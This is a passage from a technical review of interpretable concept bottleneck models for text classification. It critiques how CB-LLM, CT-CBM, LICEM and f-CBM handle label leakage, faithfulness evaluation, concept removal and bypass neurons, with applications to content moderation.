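That is the similarity score multiplied by the probability of the concept's class. If 90% of reviews like the lobster review are negative, "amazing flavors" would get 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 and "overpriced" would get 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45. The neuron called "amazing flavors" would then estimate something like "talks about flavours, in a review that is probably positive". Sun and colleagues use a different similarity function, so their network may not follow this formula exactly, but it can still match its targets better by using the probability of the concept's class.

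This is leakage that the developers build into the concept predictor's targets, so a more accurate predictor carries more information about the label. In other bottlenecks, the predictor picks up this information even though its targets describe only the concepts. Rounding CB-LLM's targets to yes or no would not remove the leakage, because every concept marked yes would still belong to the true class.

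The correction fixes some errors. If the embedding model gives "amazing flavors" a high score for a negative review about bland food, zero is the right value. ChatGPT listed each concept as typical of its class, so a concept from the positive list is probably absent from most negative reviews. But the procedure never checks whether it is absent from a particular text. The problem is clearest for news, where one of the concepts for business stories is "words related to currency, money". A story about a country's collapsing currency contains such words, but the correction sets the target to zero if the story is labeled "world".

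The correction also does not remove errors within a class. In the table, the reviewer never mentions the staff, but "rude staff" keeps its score of 0.10 because the review is negative.

In moderation, these errors would occur in difficult cases. "Uses a slur" would be one of the concepts listed for hateful comments. If someone quotes a slur to report abuse they received, and annotators correctly label the comment harmless, the target for "uses a slur" would be zero. The network would learn to give low slur scores to comments that contain slurs but seem harmless. A moderator would correctly judge such a score to be wrong, even though the network was trained to produce it.

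The trained network doesn't reproduce the targets perfectly. The lobster example is based on a published case, a Yelp review that the model classified as negative because of the high price. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" determined the new prediction. Both neurons must therefore have been active on a negative review, where the correction would have set their targets to zero. This counts against the most extreme interpretation, that every neuron only detects its class. To find out how far the label has distorted the scores, researchers could collect positive and negative reviews that praise the food in similar terms, have people confirm that the praise is similar, and compare the scores for "amazing flavors".

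### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

The correction makes the model considerably more accurate. The third row of the table shows a comparison system that combines the approaches of Text Bottleneck Models and C3M and uses Llama 3 to label the concepts for 1,000 texts per data set. The last row shows RoBERTa trained on the class labels in the ordinary way.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
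|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.993 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.984 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 0.946 | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.992 |

CB-LLM roughly matches the ordinary model when the correction is applied, and does slightly better on Yelp and DBpedia. Without the correction, it is less accurate than the comparison system on every data set except AG News, although Sun and colleagues write that the uncorrected version significantly outperforms that system.

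They conclude that the correction effectively fixes inaccurate concept scores. However, the only new information it adds about each text is the label. The correction lets RoBERTa learn from that label, as in ordinary fine-tuning, whereas otherwise RoBERTa learns only from similarity scores and the label affects only the final linear layer. This alone could explain why the corrected model performs like a fine-tuned one, whether or not its concept scores are any better.

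A control experiment could separate the two explanations by assigning the 248 Yelp concepts to the positive and negative lists at random and applying the same correction. The targets would still reveal the label, but "rude staff" might be a sign of a good review. If accuracy stayed near 0.98, it would not depend on whether the concepts made sense.

The published explanations also suggest that accuracy depends little on which concepts the model uses. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system with the same backbone, correction and number of Yelp concepts. Both papers include an explanation for the same review, in which a customer liked the food and helpful staff at a restaurant near a cinema and enjoyed trying sushi for the first time. The earlier version's reasons for calling the review positive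 are "welcoming and friendly staff", "clean and inviting ambiance", "amazing flavors", "great warranty and support" and "delicious food". The later version's reasons are "responsive concierge service", "quiet and relaxing atmosphere", "engaging podcasts", "quick and easy setup" and "clear signage for directions".

The two lists have no concept in common, and most of the second is unrelated to the review. Yet the two versions are almost equally accurate on Yelp, at about 98%. "Engaging podcasts" is on the list because ChatGPT was asked for features of reviews of all kinds of business, including media. The correction does not change the concept's score on any positive review, so the concept can become another sign that a review is positive.

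Other explanations have the same fault. For a customer's complaint that a $25 haircut now costs $32, the reasons include "excessive fees", which fits, but also "excessive ads" and "no valet service". For a one-sentence film review about a lack of passion and uniqueness, the reasons include poor voice-over narration and an excessive runtime. The researchers say they chose these examples at random, so they are probably not unusual failures. The concepts all suit the predicted label, but a reader who took them as claims about the text would often be misled.

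### Two human studies of "faithfulness"

Sun and colleagues evaluated what they call faithfulness by asking paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, of "activation faithfulness", workers saw the name of a concept and the five texts on which its neuron was most active. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the texts matched the concept. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the comparison system with labels from Llama 3 averaged 2.75, but they tied at 3.47 on film reviews.

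This study only partly tests whether scores track their named concepts. The researchers tested the five most active concepts for each data set, with three workers per question, so each system's average is based on just 60 ratings. The five top texts can show that a neuron's highest scores are sensible, but not whether the neuron misses most texts that contain the concept, or whether its moderate scores, which also enter explanations, reflect the concept. For example, "Engaging podcasts" might pass this test if its top five texts were all about podcasts, and still appear as a reason for liking a sushi restaurant.

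The workers also rated generously. In the earlier paper, Sun and colleagues included a baseline with five randomly chosen texts, which averaged 3.15, compared with 4.03 for CB-LLM. In a larger round, the averages were 3.08 and 3.92. If unrelated texts score about 3, then a 4 is much less impressive than it looks on a scale that starts at 1. The comparison system's 2.75 and the random baseline's 3.15 come from separate studies and aren't strictly comparable, but it is odd that the comparison system scored lower than random texts.

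Even the highest-scoring texts don't always contain the concept. For "clever and unexpected humor", one is a complaint that a film treats knees in the crotch and spit in the eye as inherently funny. In that case, at least, the neuron evidently responds to humour as a topic, and not only to humour the reviewer enjoyed.

In the second study, of "contribution faithfulness", workers read a text and judged which of two explanations, each listing five concepts, was better. They preferred CB-LLM's explanation in 50% of cases (27.7% "clearly better" and 22.3% "slightly better") and the other explanation in 28.6% (14.8% and 13.8%). The paper lists another 13.8% as "equally good". The total is only 92.4%, so one of the figures may be a misprint, and the size of CB-LLM's lead is uncertain.

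It is also unclear what CB-LLM was compared with in the survey. The main text identifies the baseline as the comparison system with labels from Llama 3, but the appendix describes a baseline that picks concepts at random. The appendix's picture of the survey fits the random baseline. It shows two explanations for a negative prediction, one of which includes "excellent odor removal", "competitive interest rates" and "clean and inviting ambiance". Preferring a list of complaints to that explanation would be very weak evidence that CB-LLM explains predictions well.

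Whatever the comparison was, the workers saw only the text, the prediction and two lists of reasons. They were not shown how either model worked, so their preferences measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

The difference matters for an earlier comparison of CB-LLM models, in which Sun and colleagues found that workers preferred explanations from models with the correction to those from models without it. They concluded that the correction improves explanations. But the correction would tend to make explanations look better even if it made the scores less accurate, because it encourages every concept on the list to agree with the prediction. A list of five complaints is a convincing explanation for a negative label. Without the correction, the same review might also score high on "amazing flavors", which would be true of the text but seem a strange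 reason for the label.

Neither study addresses whether the network bases its scores on the right evidence. The classifier's structure guarantees that the label depends only on the scores, so no survey is needed to show this.

### Removing "overpriced"

The structure also makes it easy to remove a concept. Sun and colleagues call this "concept unlearning" and suggest that it could make predictions fairer. Their example is "overpriced", because people in different places disagree about what things should cost. When they switched off its neuron, the model's predictions for 2,726 reviews in the Yelp test set changed from negative to positive.

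This is good evidence that the neuron matters. Without the "overpriced" score, the model would have made a different prediction for each of those 2,726 reviews, which are about 7% of the 38,000 in the test set. An explanation that named "overpriced" would at least name a score that affected the result.

To check whether the score was about price, the researchers used a second model that judges whether one text implies another. It labeled 2,162 of the reviews (79%) as strongly implying "overpriced". They take this to mean that most of the reviews were classified as negative because of that concept. The same test for "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and the second model found the concept in 313 of those reviews (85%).

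The other 21% are 564 reviews that changed although the second model didn't find a strong complaint about price. It may have missed some complaints. For example, a customer might imply that a salad was overpriced by writing that it cost as much as a steak elsewhere. Or a review might complain only mildly about price but be so close to the boundary between positive and negative that even a small score decided its classification. In both cases, the neuron would be working as its name suggests.

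More worryingly, the neuron may partly measure how negative a review is. The correction would encourage this, because it gives "overpriced" a target of zero for every positive review, including those that complain about the price. A neuron trained on such targets can fit them better by responding to bad service or a broken product as well as to price. Switching it off would therefore also remove some of the evidence about service, and change predictions for reviews that don't complain about price. People could read a sample of the 564 reviews to see which explanation is most common.

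The 79% also needs to be compared with the share of all negative reviews in which the second model finds "overpriced". A share of 20% would make the 79% strong evidence that the neuron tracks price, while a share of 70% would mean the neuron is barely selective. The 79% also doesn't show how many reviews complained about price but stayed negative, possibly because their other complaints were enough.

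"Unlearning" overstates what happens. RoBERTa still computes the same information about price, and the concept list still includes "excessive fees", which can carry much of that information. To show that the model no longer uses price, researchers would have to edit the price complaints in a set of reviews and confirm that the predictions stay the same.

Removing the concept also lowers accuracy. If the model started with the 98.1% accuracy reported for Yelp, it misclassified about 740 reviews. Even if the removal corrected all of these errors, nearly 2,000 of the 2,726 changed predictions had been correct before. Accuracy, measured against the reviewers' own ratings, would fall to about 95% at best. Someone who wants to ignore price may accept this, since those ratings are no longer quite what they want to predict. But for the same reason, they can't use accuracy to check whether the removal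 worked as intended.

### Generating text with unnamed neurons

Sun and colleagues also built a version of CB-LLM that writes text, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, and a few concepts don't contain enough information to predict the next token. Knowing that a story is about sport doesn't help much in deciding whether the next word should be "the" or "Chicago".

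They therefore add a second set of neurons beside the concept neurons. These "unsupervised" neurons have no names and can carry any information that helps to predict the next token. The final layer receives both sets, so information can bypass the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues recognise the risk that the prediction will rely entirely on the unnamed neurons. The concept neurons could then be accurate but have no effect on the prediction.

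Their remedy is adversarial training, in which two parts of the system learn to work against each other. A linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unsupervised neurons alone, and training rewards it for being right. Meanwhile, training adjusts the unsupervised neurons so that the classifier gives every concept the same probability. The loss for this second part is the negative entropy of the classifier's probabilities p:

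Lₑ = Σ p log p, averaged over the texts

With four news topics, predicted probabilities of 0.97 for one topic and 0.01 for each of the others give a loss of about −0.17. A probability of 0.25 for every topic gives about −1.39, the lowest possible value. Training therefore reduces this loss by making the unsupervised neurons useless for identifying the topic, so the final layer has to get the topic from the concept neurons. The full loss adds this term to the classifier's own loss, the errors in predicting concepts and tokens, and a penalty that keeps the concept weights sparse. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

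The CB-LLM paper tests whether the concept neurons detect concepts and whether they influence the text. For detection, it measures how often the most active neuron matches the text's true class. For influence, it sets one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, lets the model write 100 tokens with no prompt, and uses a separate classifier to decide whether the result belongs to the intended class. It calls the success rate steerability. The last column shows the rate expected if the neurons had no influence and the model wrote equally often about every class.

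| Data set | Detection, with adversarial training | Detection, without | Steerability, with adversarial training | Steerability, without | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Adversarial training barely changes how accurately the concept neurons detect a text's category, but it greatly improves their control over what the model generates. Without it, the neurons identify the category of DBpedia texts 99.3% of the time, but setting them produces the intended category only 21% of the time, because the model writes mostly without using them. Measuring detection accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the effect of adversarial training.

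Sun and colleagues describe steerability without adversarial training as close to random generation. This is fair for SST2, but the score of 0.52 on AG News is twice the chance rate, and 0.21 on DBpedia is about three times. On those two datasets, the neurons had lost most of their influence but kept some.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that a bypass can make accurate concept scores nearly irrelevant. They apply to text generation, which requires the unnamed neurons, so the effect might be smaller in a classifier with a bypass, such as the adjective model with an added embedding.

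### How far adversarial training closes the bypass

High steerability shows that the concept neurons can control the text when set to a high value, but it is weaker evidence of how much they control it at the values they normally have. The test also starts without a prompt, so no earlier text conflicts with the setting. Setting "sport" to 100 might be less effective if a user had already written two paragraphs about the stock market.

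The adversarial classifier is linear, so it can detect only simple patterns in the unsupervised neurons. Suppose two of them, a and b, each take the value 3 or −3, with the same sign in sports stories and opposite signs in business stories, and all four combinations are equally common. The classifier adds weighted values of a and b, so it can't represent whether their signs match. Its training loss is lowest when it gives both topics a probability of 0.5, which is also what it would do if the neurons contained no information about the topic.

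The final layer can still use them. It could score "goal" as a + b, "match" as −a − b, "market" as a − b and "shares" as b − a. In a sports story, either "goal" or "match" scores 6 and the other three words score 0 or less. In a business story, "market" or "shares" scores 6. The unsupervised neurons would then determine the topic of the next word, even though the classifier couldn't detect that topic from them. The high steerability suggests that Llama 3 didn't rely heavily on such patterns, but training a more flexible classifier on the finished neurons would test this more directly.

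The method's results also vary between models. Even with adversarial training, steerability on AG News was only 0.62 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.90 for Llama 2 13B. Adversarial training also removes only information about the listed concepts from the unnamed neurons. If the list contains only news topics, those neurons can still carry tone, dialect or attitude to a group, none of which appears in the explanation.

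CB-LLM loses some fluency. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns a text a lower probability. Adversarial training raised perplexity from 59 to 116 on SST2 and made little difference on the other datasets. On Yelp, CB-LLM's perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. The researchers consider these differences unimportant because perplexity rises to around 500 when sentences stop being fluent.

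In this version, the concepts for all four data sets are the labels. AG News, for example, has four concept neurons, for world, sport, business and technology news. "Concept accuracy" is therefore ordinary classification accuracy, and the neurons don't break the label down into reasons. Sun and colleagues say that their embedding method could supply finer concepts, but the steerability results don't show whether a model would respond as reliably to hundreds of overlapping concepts.

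### A chatbot with four named neurons

The application closest to content moderation is a chatbot that detects harmful requests. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 on two collections of toxic and ordinary conversations and gave it four named neurons. One is active when the user's request is harmless, another is active when the request is harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The researchers report a detection accuracy of 0.9996 and a steerability of 0.9137.

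An accuracy of 0.9996 means four mistakes in 10,000 requests, remarkably few for a judgment on which people often disagree. The test requests came from the same collections as the training data. If one collection supplied most of the harmful requests and the other most of the harmless ones, the neuron could have learned to distinguish the collections by style. Testing it on a third collection would show whether it recognises harm. So would testing it on pairs of requests that share an alarming word, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a frozen computer program.

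The published example colours each word of a request according to how active the "harmful" neuron is at that point, with deep red on words such as "kill" and "people". This helps a reader see when the model began to treat the request as harmful. In a similar display for restaurant reviews, the neuron stays neutral at the word "zero" and turns strongly positive at "zero complaints", so its activation can depend on context. But because the colour at a word reflects everything the model has processed up to that word, deep red on "people" doesn't mean that "people" was the cause.

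The design restates the model's decision without giving a reason for it. The "harmful" neuron has the same name as the label, so a moderator can't use it to find out whether the request contained a threat, asked for instructions to hurt someone or insulted a group. From these four neurons, a user can learn only that the model classified the request as harmful and that the setting for the reply was "toxic", although Sun and colleagues write that interpretable neurons let users trace the reasoning behind harmful outputs.

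Detecting a harmful request doesn't by itself make the chatbot refuse it. The chatbot has separate neurons for the request and the reply, so someone has to set the reply neurons to "harmless" or write a rule that does so. The steerability score implies that about 9% of replies didn't follow the setting. The score combines results for the "harmless" and "toxic" settings, so it can't be used to tell how many replies were still toxic under the "harmless" setting, which a site would need to know. Anyone able to change the neurons can also choose "toxic", and the researchers' example shows the chatbot giving both a harmless and a toxic reply to the same harmful request.

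## Adding missing concepts or richer concept representations

A bottleneck that can't tell an attack from a post quoting it needs more information about the text. Developers could add the concept "quotes someone else's words", which a moderator can check. Fixing the next mistake may require another concept, though, and a long list of concepts is expensive to annotate and hard to read. Developers could instead represent each existing concept with more information, such as a list of numbers in place of a single score. This may improve accuracy without adding concepts, but the concept names no longer describe everything that affects the label.

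A concept list is complete if the concepts suffice to predict the label. Researchers can test this with people's concept annotations or with the model's own concept scores. If the scores predict the label but the annotations don't, the list is incomplete and the scores probably leak information about the label.

### CT-CBM: adding concepts until the scores suffice

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) turn an ordinary text classifier, such as BERT, into a bottleneck called CT-CBM. They argue that C3M and CB-LLM use too many concepts and don't ensure that the model detects them accurately. They also say that the Text Bottleneck Model isn't strictly a bottleneck, because GPT-4 scores the concepts whenever the system is in use. Whether it counts as one is a matter of definition, since the label still depends only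 on the scores, but using GPT-4 does make the system expensive to run.

CT-CBM finds candidate concepts with Gemma-2-9B, which Bhan and colleagues consider a small language model. Gemma lists the main topics of each text, which takes one request per text instead of one per text-concept pair. A clustering program groups topics with similar meanings, and Gemma names each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" are both grouped under "supernatural entities".

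The program then ranks the candidates by importance multiplied by identifiability. Both use h(x), the original classifier's embedding of a text. Each concept gets a direction in the space of embeddings:

γ(c) = (average h(x) of texts with c) − (average h(x) of texts without c)

Importance estimates how much of the classifier's evidence for the correct label lies along this direction. To measure identifiability, the program marks the concept as present in every text further along the direction than the median text, then calculates the F1 score of these guesses.

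The median is an odd threshold for rare concepts because it always marks half the texts. If 5% of comments contain a threat and all of them lie above the median, the program finds every threat but also wrongly marks another 45% of comments, giving an F1 of about 0.18. A list of moderation concepts built this way might leave out threats even if the classifier could detect them perfectly with a better threshold.

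The first concept list covers at least 99% of the training texts, and the program adds further concepts in rounds. In each round it trains two versions of the model. If g is the concept predictor and f the label predictor, they are

simple version: f(g(h(x)))

residual version: f(g(h(x))) + r(h(x))

The residual connection r bypasses the concepts, as the embedding does in the fused adjective model, but here Bhan and colleagues use it to measure what the concepts are missing. Once the model without r reaches 95% of the accuracy of the model with it, they consider the concept list complete and discard r, which leaves a strict bottleneck.

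However, they train the concept scores and the label jointly, so the simple version can catch up in accuracy either because its concept list is complete or because its scores leak. Comparing accuracies can't distinguish the two. They argue that the residual reduces leakage by giving the extra information another route, but they don't measure leakage, and the finished model no longer has the residual.

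These are the results with BERT. All three bottlenecks had access to concepts from C3M's procedure, with Gemma as the annotator. Concept F1 measures how well each model's scores match the annotations.

| Data set | Accuracy, original classifier | Accuracy, CT-CBM | Concept F1, C3M | Concept F1, CB-LLM | Concept F1, CT-CBM | Concepts, C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts, CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
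| AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 79.5 | 56.0 | 92.9 | 63 | 18 |
| Legal provisions | 95.6 | 96.1 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 80.2 | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 53.5 | 29.2 | 62.3 | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 92.7 | 68.7 | 29.8 | 84.5 | 68 | 14 |

A list of 12 to 18 concepts is an improvement because it is short enough for a person to check. The higher F1 is less impressive because CT-CBM favours concepts that are easy to detect. If a model detects "insult" with an F1 of 0.9 and "dehumanises a group" with 0.5, dropping the second concept raises the average from 0.7 to 0.9 without improving either score. The researchers also had to convert CB-LLM's numerical scores to yes or no, which may explain some of its low results.

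CT-CBM is much worse at detecting concepts it finds itself. With its own concepts and annotations, its F1 was 52.1 on AG News and 50.4 on film genres, but 81.1 on DBpedia. One possible reason is that Gemma lists only a few topics per text. If Gemma lists "company profits" for a story about shares but omits "stock market", the annotation may wrongly mark "stock market" as absent.

On medical abstracts, the dataset closest to clinical text, CT-CBM was six points less accurate than the original classifier, reaching only 90% of its accuracy. However, the stopping rule compares CT-CBM with the residual version, which may itself have been less accurate than the original. The other two bottlenecks lost about as much accuracy. With DeBERTa, a larger classifier, the loss was 2.6 points.

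The choice of concepts mattered little for accuracy. When Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 90.5 on AG News and from 92.7 to 91.7 on film genres. This is partly because the program keeps adding concepts until the model is accurate enough, but it added few extra (an average of 13.5 concepts instead of 12 on AG News, and 14.1 instead of 14 on film genres). Many different lists of concepts may be adequate for sorting news, or leaky scores may make up for poorly chosen concepts.

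One published example suggests that some concept scores don't match their names. Replacing "stock" with "man" in a business story changed the prediction to sport, and the leading concept changed from "financial terms related to money" to "acronyms and initials". The edit added no acronym, so either the acronym score was already high and became decisive when the financial score fell, or it rose for a reason unrelated to acronyms.

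Moreau and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop CT-CBM, later measured leakage in a version of it built on a different network. Leakage was 0.244 on AG News and 0.448 on DBpedia. A value of 0 would mean that a concept's score contains no more information about the label than the concept's annotation does. The residual connection evidently did not prevent leakage in that version.

### LICEM: a new linear rule for each text

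De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, keep the list short and represent each concept by a vector, a list of numbers computed from the text. Earlier models with such concept embeddings predicted the label directly from the vectors, whose individual numbers have no readable meaning. LICEM instead uses the vectors to write a linear rule, and then applies that rule to ordinary concept scores. If vⱼ is the vector for concept j, and there are m concepts, then

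score: ĉⱼ = s(vⱼ)

weight of concept j for class i: ŵᵢⱼ = ρᵢ(vⱼ)

bias for class i: b̂ᵢ = βᵢ(v₁, …, vₘ)

prediction: ŷᵢ = σ(Σⱼ ŵᵢⱼĉⱼ + b̂ᵢ)

Here s, ρ and β are trained networks, and σ turns the sums into probabilities. In a second version, called self-generative, the language model Mixtral 8x7B answers yes or no for each concept, and its answers replace the scores ĉⱼ. The weights and bias still come from the vectors.

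It is reasonable to let a concept's weight vary with the text, as LICEM does. In one example, a patient mentions a drug's side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. A fixed rule counts the side effects against the drug, whereas LICEM can give them a small weight. In content moderation, it could likewise reduce the weight of a slur that the writer is only quoting.

Suppose a comment scores 0.9 on "uses a slur" and the bias term is −1. With a fixed weight of 3, the logit is 1.7 and the probability of "hateful" is about 0.85. If LICEM sets a weight of 0.2 for this comment, the logit is −0.82 and the probability is about 0.31. The moderator can see that the slur contributed only 0.18, but not why its weight was so small. The network may have responded to signs of a quotation or to the writer's dialect.

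### Whether a rule that changes still constrains the decision

Unlike a fixed rule, LICEM doesn't guarantee that two texts with the same scores get the same label. Its formula can even reproduce a black-box classifier that works from the same vectors, if every weight is 0 and the bias equals the classifier's logit. Without a bias, a large enough weight on any concept with a non-zero score would do the same.

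De Santis and colleagues penalise large weights and biases to discourage this, but they multiply each penalty by only 0.000001. A bias of 5 adds at most 0.000025 to the loss. That bias alone can raise the probability of a correct label from 0.5 to 0.993, which reduces the prediction error in the loss by about 0.69.

The table compares the accuracy of the self-generative version with that of bottlenecks that receive the same answers from Mixtral but use a fixed label predictor. The difference measures how much accuracy the changing rule adds.

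| Data set | Classes | Concepts | Fixed linear rule | Fixed decision tree | LICEM | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 4 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| Depression posts | 2 | 6 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Banking questions | 77 | 4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 89.3 | 91.8 |
| Requests to an assistant | 151 | 4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 76.9 | 85.1 |

The four concepts in the banking task are mentioning a transaction, describing a problem, referring to an account and asking for help. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so a fixed rule that uses only these answers can predict at most 16 of the 77 classes. If the classes are equally common, it can be right at most 21% of the time. LICEM is right 89% of the time, so most of its correct answers must depend on information in the weights and bias that isn't in the four answers. An explanation such as "describes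 a problem, asks for help" can't account for the choice between dozens of possible problems.

The depression posts matter more for sensitive uses. The six concepts are self-deprecation, loss of interest, hopelessness, sleep disturbances, appetite changes and fatigue. A small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, applied to the same answers, were also about 82% accurate. Four different fixed predictors therefore reached the same level, which is probably close to the highest accuracy possible from Mixtral's answers alone. LICEM's extra 15 points come from other information in the text. When a clinician sees "hopelessness" beside a flagged post, the concept may be correctly identified but not what decided the classification.

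The formula also makes it hard for LICEM to use the absence of a concept. The explanation lists each concept's contribution, ŵᵢⱼĉⱼ, which is 0 whenever the score is 0. For restaurants, the concepts include "good food" and "good service". If a reviewer dislikes everything, all the scores are 0, so the label depends only on the bias, which the explanation doesn't list.

*Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system that limited each weight to between −1 and 1, but its explanations were still incomplete. For example, one reviewer praised a restaurant's food but felt rushed and found the room too noisy. The linear version correctly predicted a positive label, but its whole explanation was "+1 good food", which doesn't show why the two complaints didn't matter. A related model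 that generates a logical rule for each text listed the good food, the poor service and the noise, but incorrectly predicted a negative label.

De Santis and colleagues argue that the concept scores influence LICEM's predictions. They gradually raised the probability of replacing predicted scores with true ones and measured the area under the curve of accuracy gains. For the self-generative version, the area was 3.0 on restaurant reviews, 5.4 on Italian social media comments and 3.1 on drug reviews. For the fixed linear rule, it was 2.9, 4.8 and 2.5. LICEM therefore benefits from corrections at least as much as the linear rule, although it usually starts from higher accuracy. They also found strong effects in a second test, which measures how far predictions change when a concept changes. They take this as a sign that LICEM relies more on the scores than on the vectors, and so should leak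 less.

That inference goes too far, because the tests show that changing a score matters when the rule is fixed, but not how much the rule matters when the scores are fixed. The tests also cover only data sets with annotated concepts, which exclude the depression posts and banking questions, where the changing rule added most. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by swapping the weights and biases between pairs of posts with identical concept answers and counting how often the labels change. The arithmetic above implies that labels would change often for the banking questions.

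De Santis and colleagues suggest that LICEM could help moderators by explaining why it identified a post as harmful. It could show which concepts it counted, but not why it counted the same concept differently in someone else's post. One remedy is to make the context a concept too. The decision tree in xList-Hate includes a question about whether the writer endorses the message. If the writer is only quoting it, the answer can change the decision, and the moderator can see that answer. This requires an extra question, but two comments with the same ten answers still get the same label.

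### f-CBM: a penalty on leakage

Moreau and colleagues keep one score per concept and a label predictor that stays the same for every text. Their system, f-CBM, adds a penalty for scores that contain too much information about the label. For concept j, with true value cⱼ and predicted score ĉⱼ, the penalty is

L_leak = [(I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)) / H(y)]²

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. If the true value of "insult" removes 20% of this uncertainty and the score removes 50%, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. A score that removes only 10% also incurs a penalty, of 0.01, because it has lost information that the concept should provide. The full training loss is

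L = L_label + λL_concept + λ_leak αL_leak

The program rescales the last two terms to keep them comparable with the first. α rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model begins to learn the concepts before the penalty takes full effect.

The second change replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. A linear predictor may be too simple for the task, and joint training may then distort the concept scores to compensate. The network uses a learned curve in place of each weight and adds up the results, so raising "insult" from 0.2 to 0.4 might matter more than raising it from 0.8 to 1. A person can still plot each curve, and the curves don't change with the text.

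The ablation, which removes one component at a time, used illustrated news articles about sport, music, food and technology. The penalty reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Replacing the linear predictor with curves reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and the error in the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107, while accuracy hardly changed. Before the penalty took effect, the score for "athletic performance" also differed between articles about food, music and technology, for no good reason. By the end of training, those differences had nearly disappeared.

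In the intervention test on the same articles, f-CBM was the only system that kept improving as more scores were set to their true values. An independently trained bottleneck improved at first and then declined slightly. CT-CBM became less accurate, although in the original CT-CBM experiments four corrections had raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News. The two tests used different data, networks and kinds of concept score, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a successful intervention test on one data set doesn't establish that a method is free of harmful leakage.

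### Results on text alone

Neither the ablation nor the intervention test shows what happens without images. Moreau and colleagues did test the complete system on text alone, using the text part of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. These are the results on AG News with the smaller version of CLIP:

| Model | Accuracy | Error in concept scores | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6 | – | – |
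| Independently trained bottleneck | 86.6 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0 | 0.101 | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6 | 0.056 | 0.005 |

On DBpedia, f-CBM reduced leakage from CT-CBM's 0.448 to 0.003, while accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%. This is good evidence that the penalty works on text by its own measure, but no one has tested whether it makes corrections to text classifiers more reliable. The CLIP text encoder can read only 77 tokens, which is enough for a short comment but far too few for most clinical notes.

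The source of f-CBM's accuracy is unclear. On AG News, f-CBM beats the independently trained bottleneck by four points, although its concept scores have a larger error and apparently leak less. Its more flexible label predictor might explain this, but adding f-CBM's components to independently trained models on two other data sets made them about 2% to 3% less accurate. Joint training may help harmlessly, by teaching the label predictor to allow for typical errors in the concept scores.

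Alternatively, the scores may leak in a way that the penalty can't detect, because it examines one concept at a time. Suppose a comment contains neither of two concepts, and their scores are n + d and −n + d, where n is a random error of around 0.05 in either direction, and d is 0.01 for hateful comments and −0.01 for the rest. Each score alone reveals little about the label, because n is much larger than d. But their sum is 0.02 for every hateful comment and −0.02 for every other comment. Measuring the information in all the scores jointly, as Makonnen and colleagues do, would test for this.

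The penalty also depends on the annotations used as ground truth. For the articles with images, these were similarity scores between the content and the concept names. Like CB-LLM's uncorrected targets, these scores can be high for a text that is about insults but contains none.

### How much accuracy the named concepts support

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on news partly because the task was easy. On photographs of 15 bird species with generated descriptions, f-CBM was 79.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. It was nine points more accurate than CT-CBM, with similar leakage (0.026 compared with 0.029). Better training and a more flexible fixed rule therefore recovered some accuracy without increasing measured leakage, but f-CBM remained 12 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier.

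In moderation or mental health, developers can estimate how much accuracy their concepts support by fitting a flexible but fixed label predictor to people's concept annotations. If that predictor is 82% accurate and the finished system is 97% accurate, the named concepts don't explain the additional 15 points. The safest way to close such a gap is to add a concept that people can annotate without knowing the label. Developers can look for one in the cases where the two models disagree. If many of these are posts about a friend's depression, the list is probably missing "describes the writer's own experience", which a reader can check against the post, unlike a weight written for that post alone.

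## Gated Concept Adapters: toxicity concepts learned first and named afterwards

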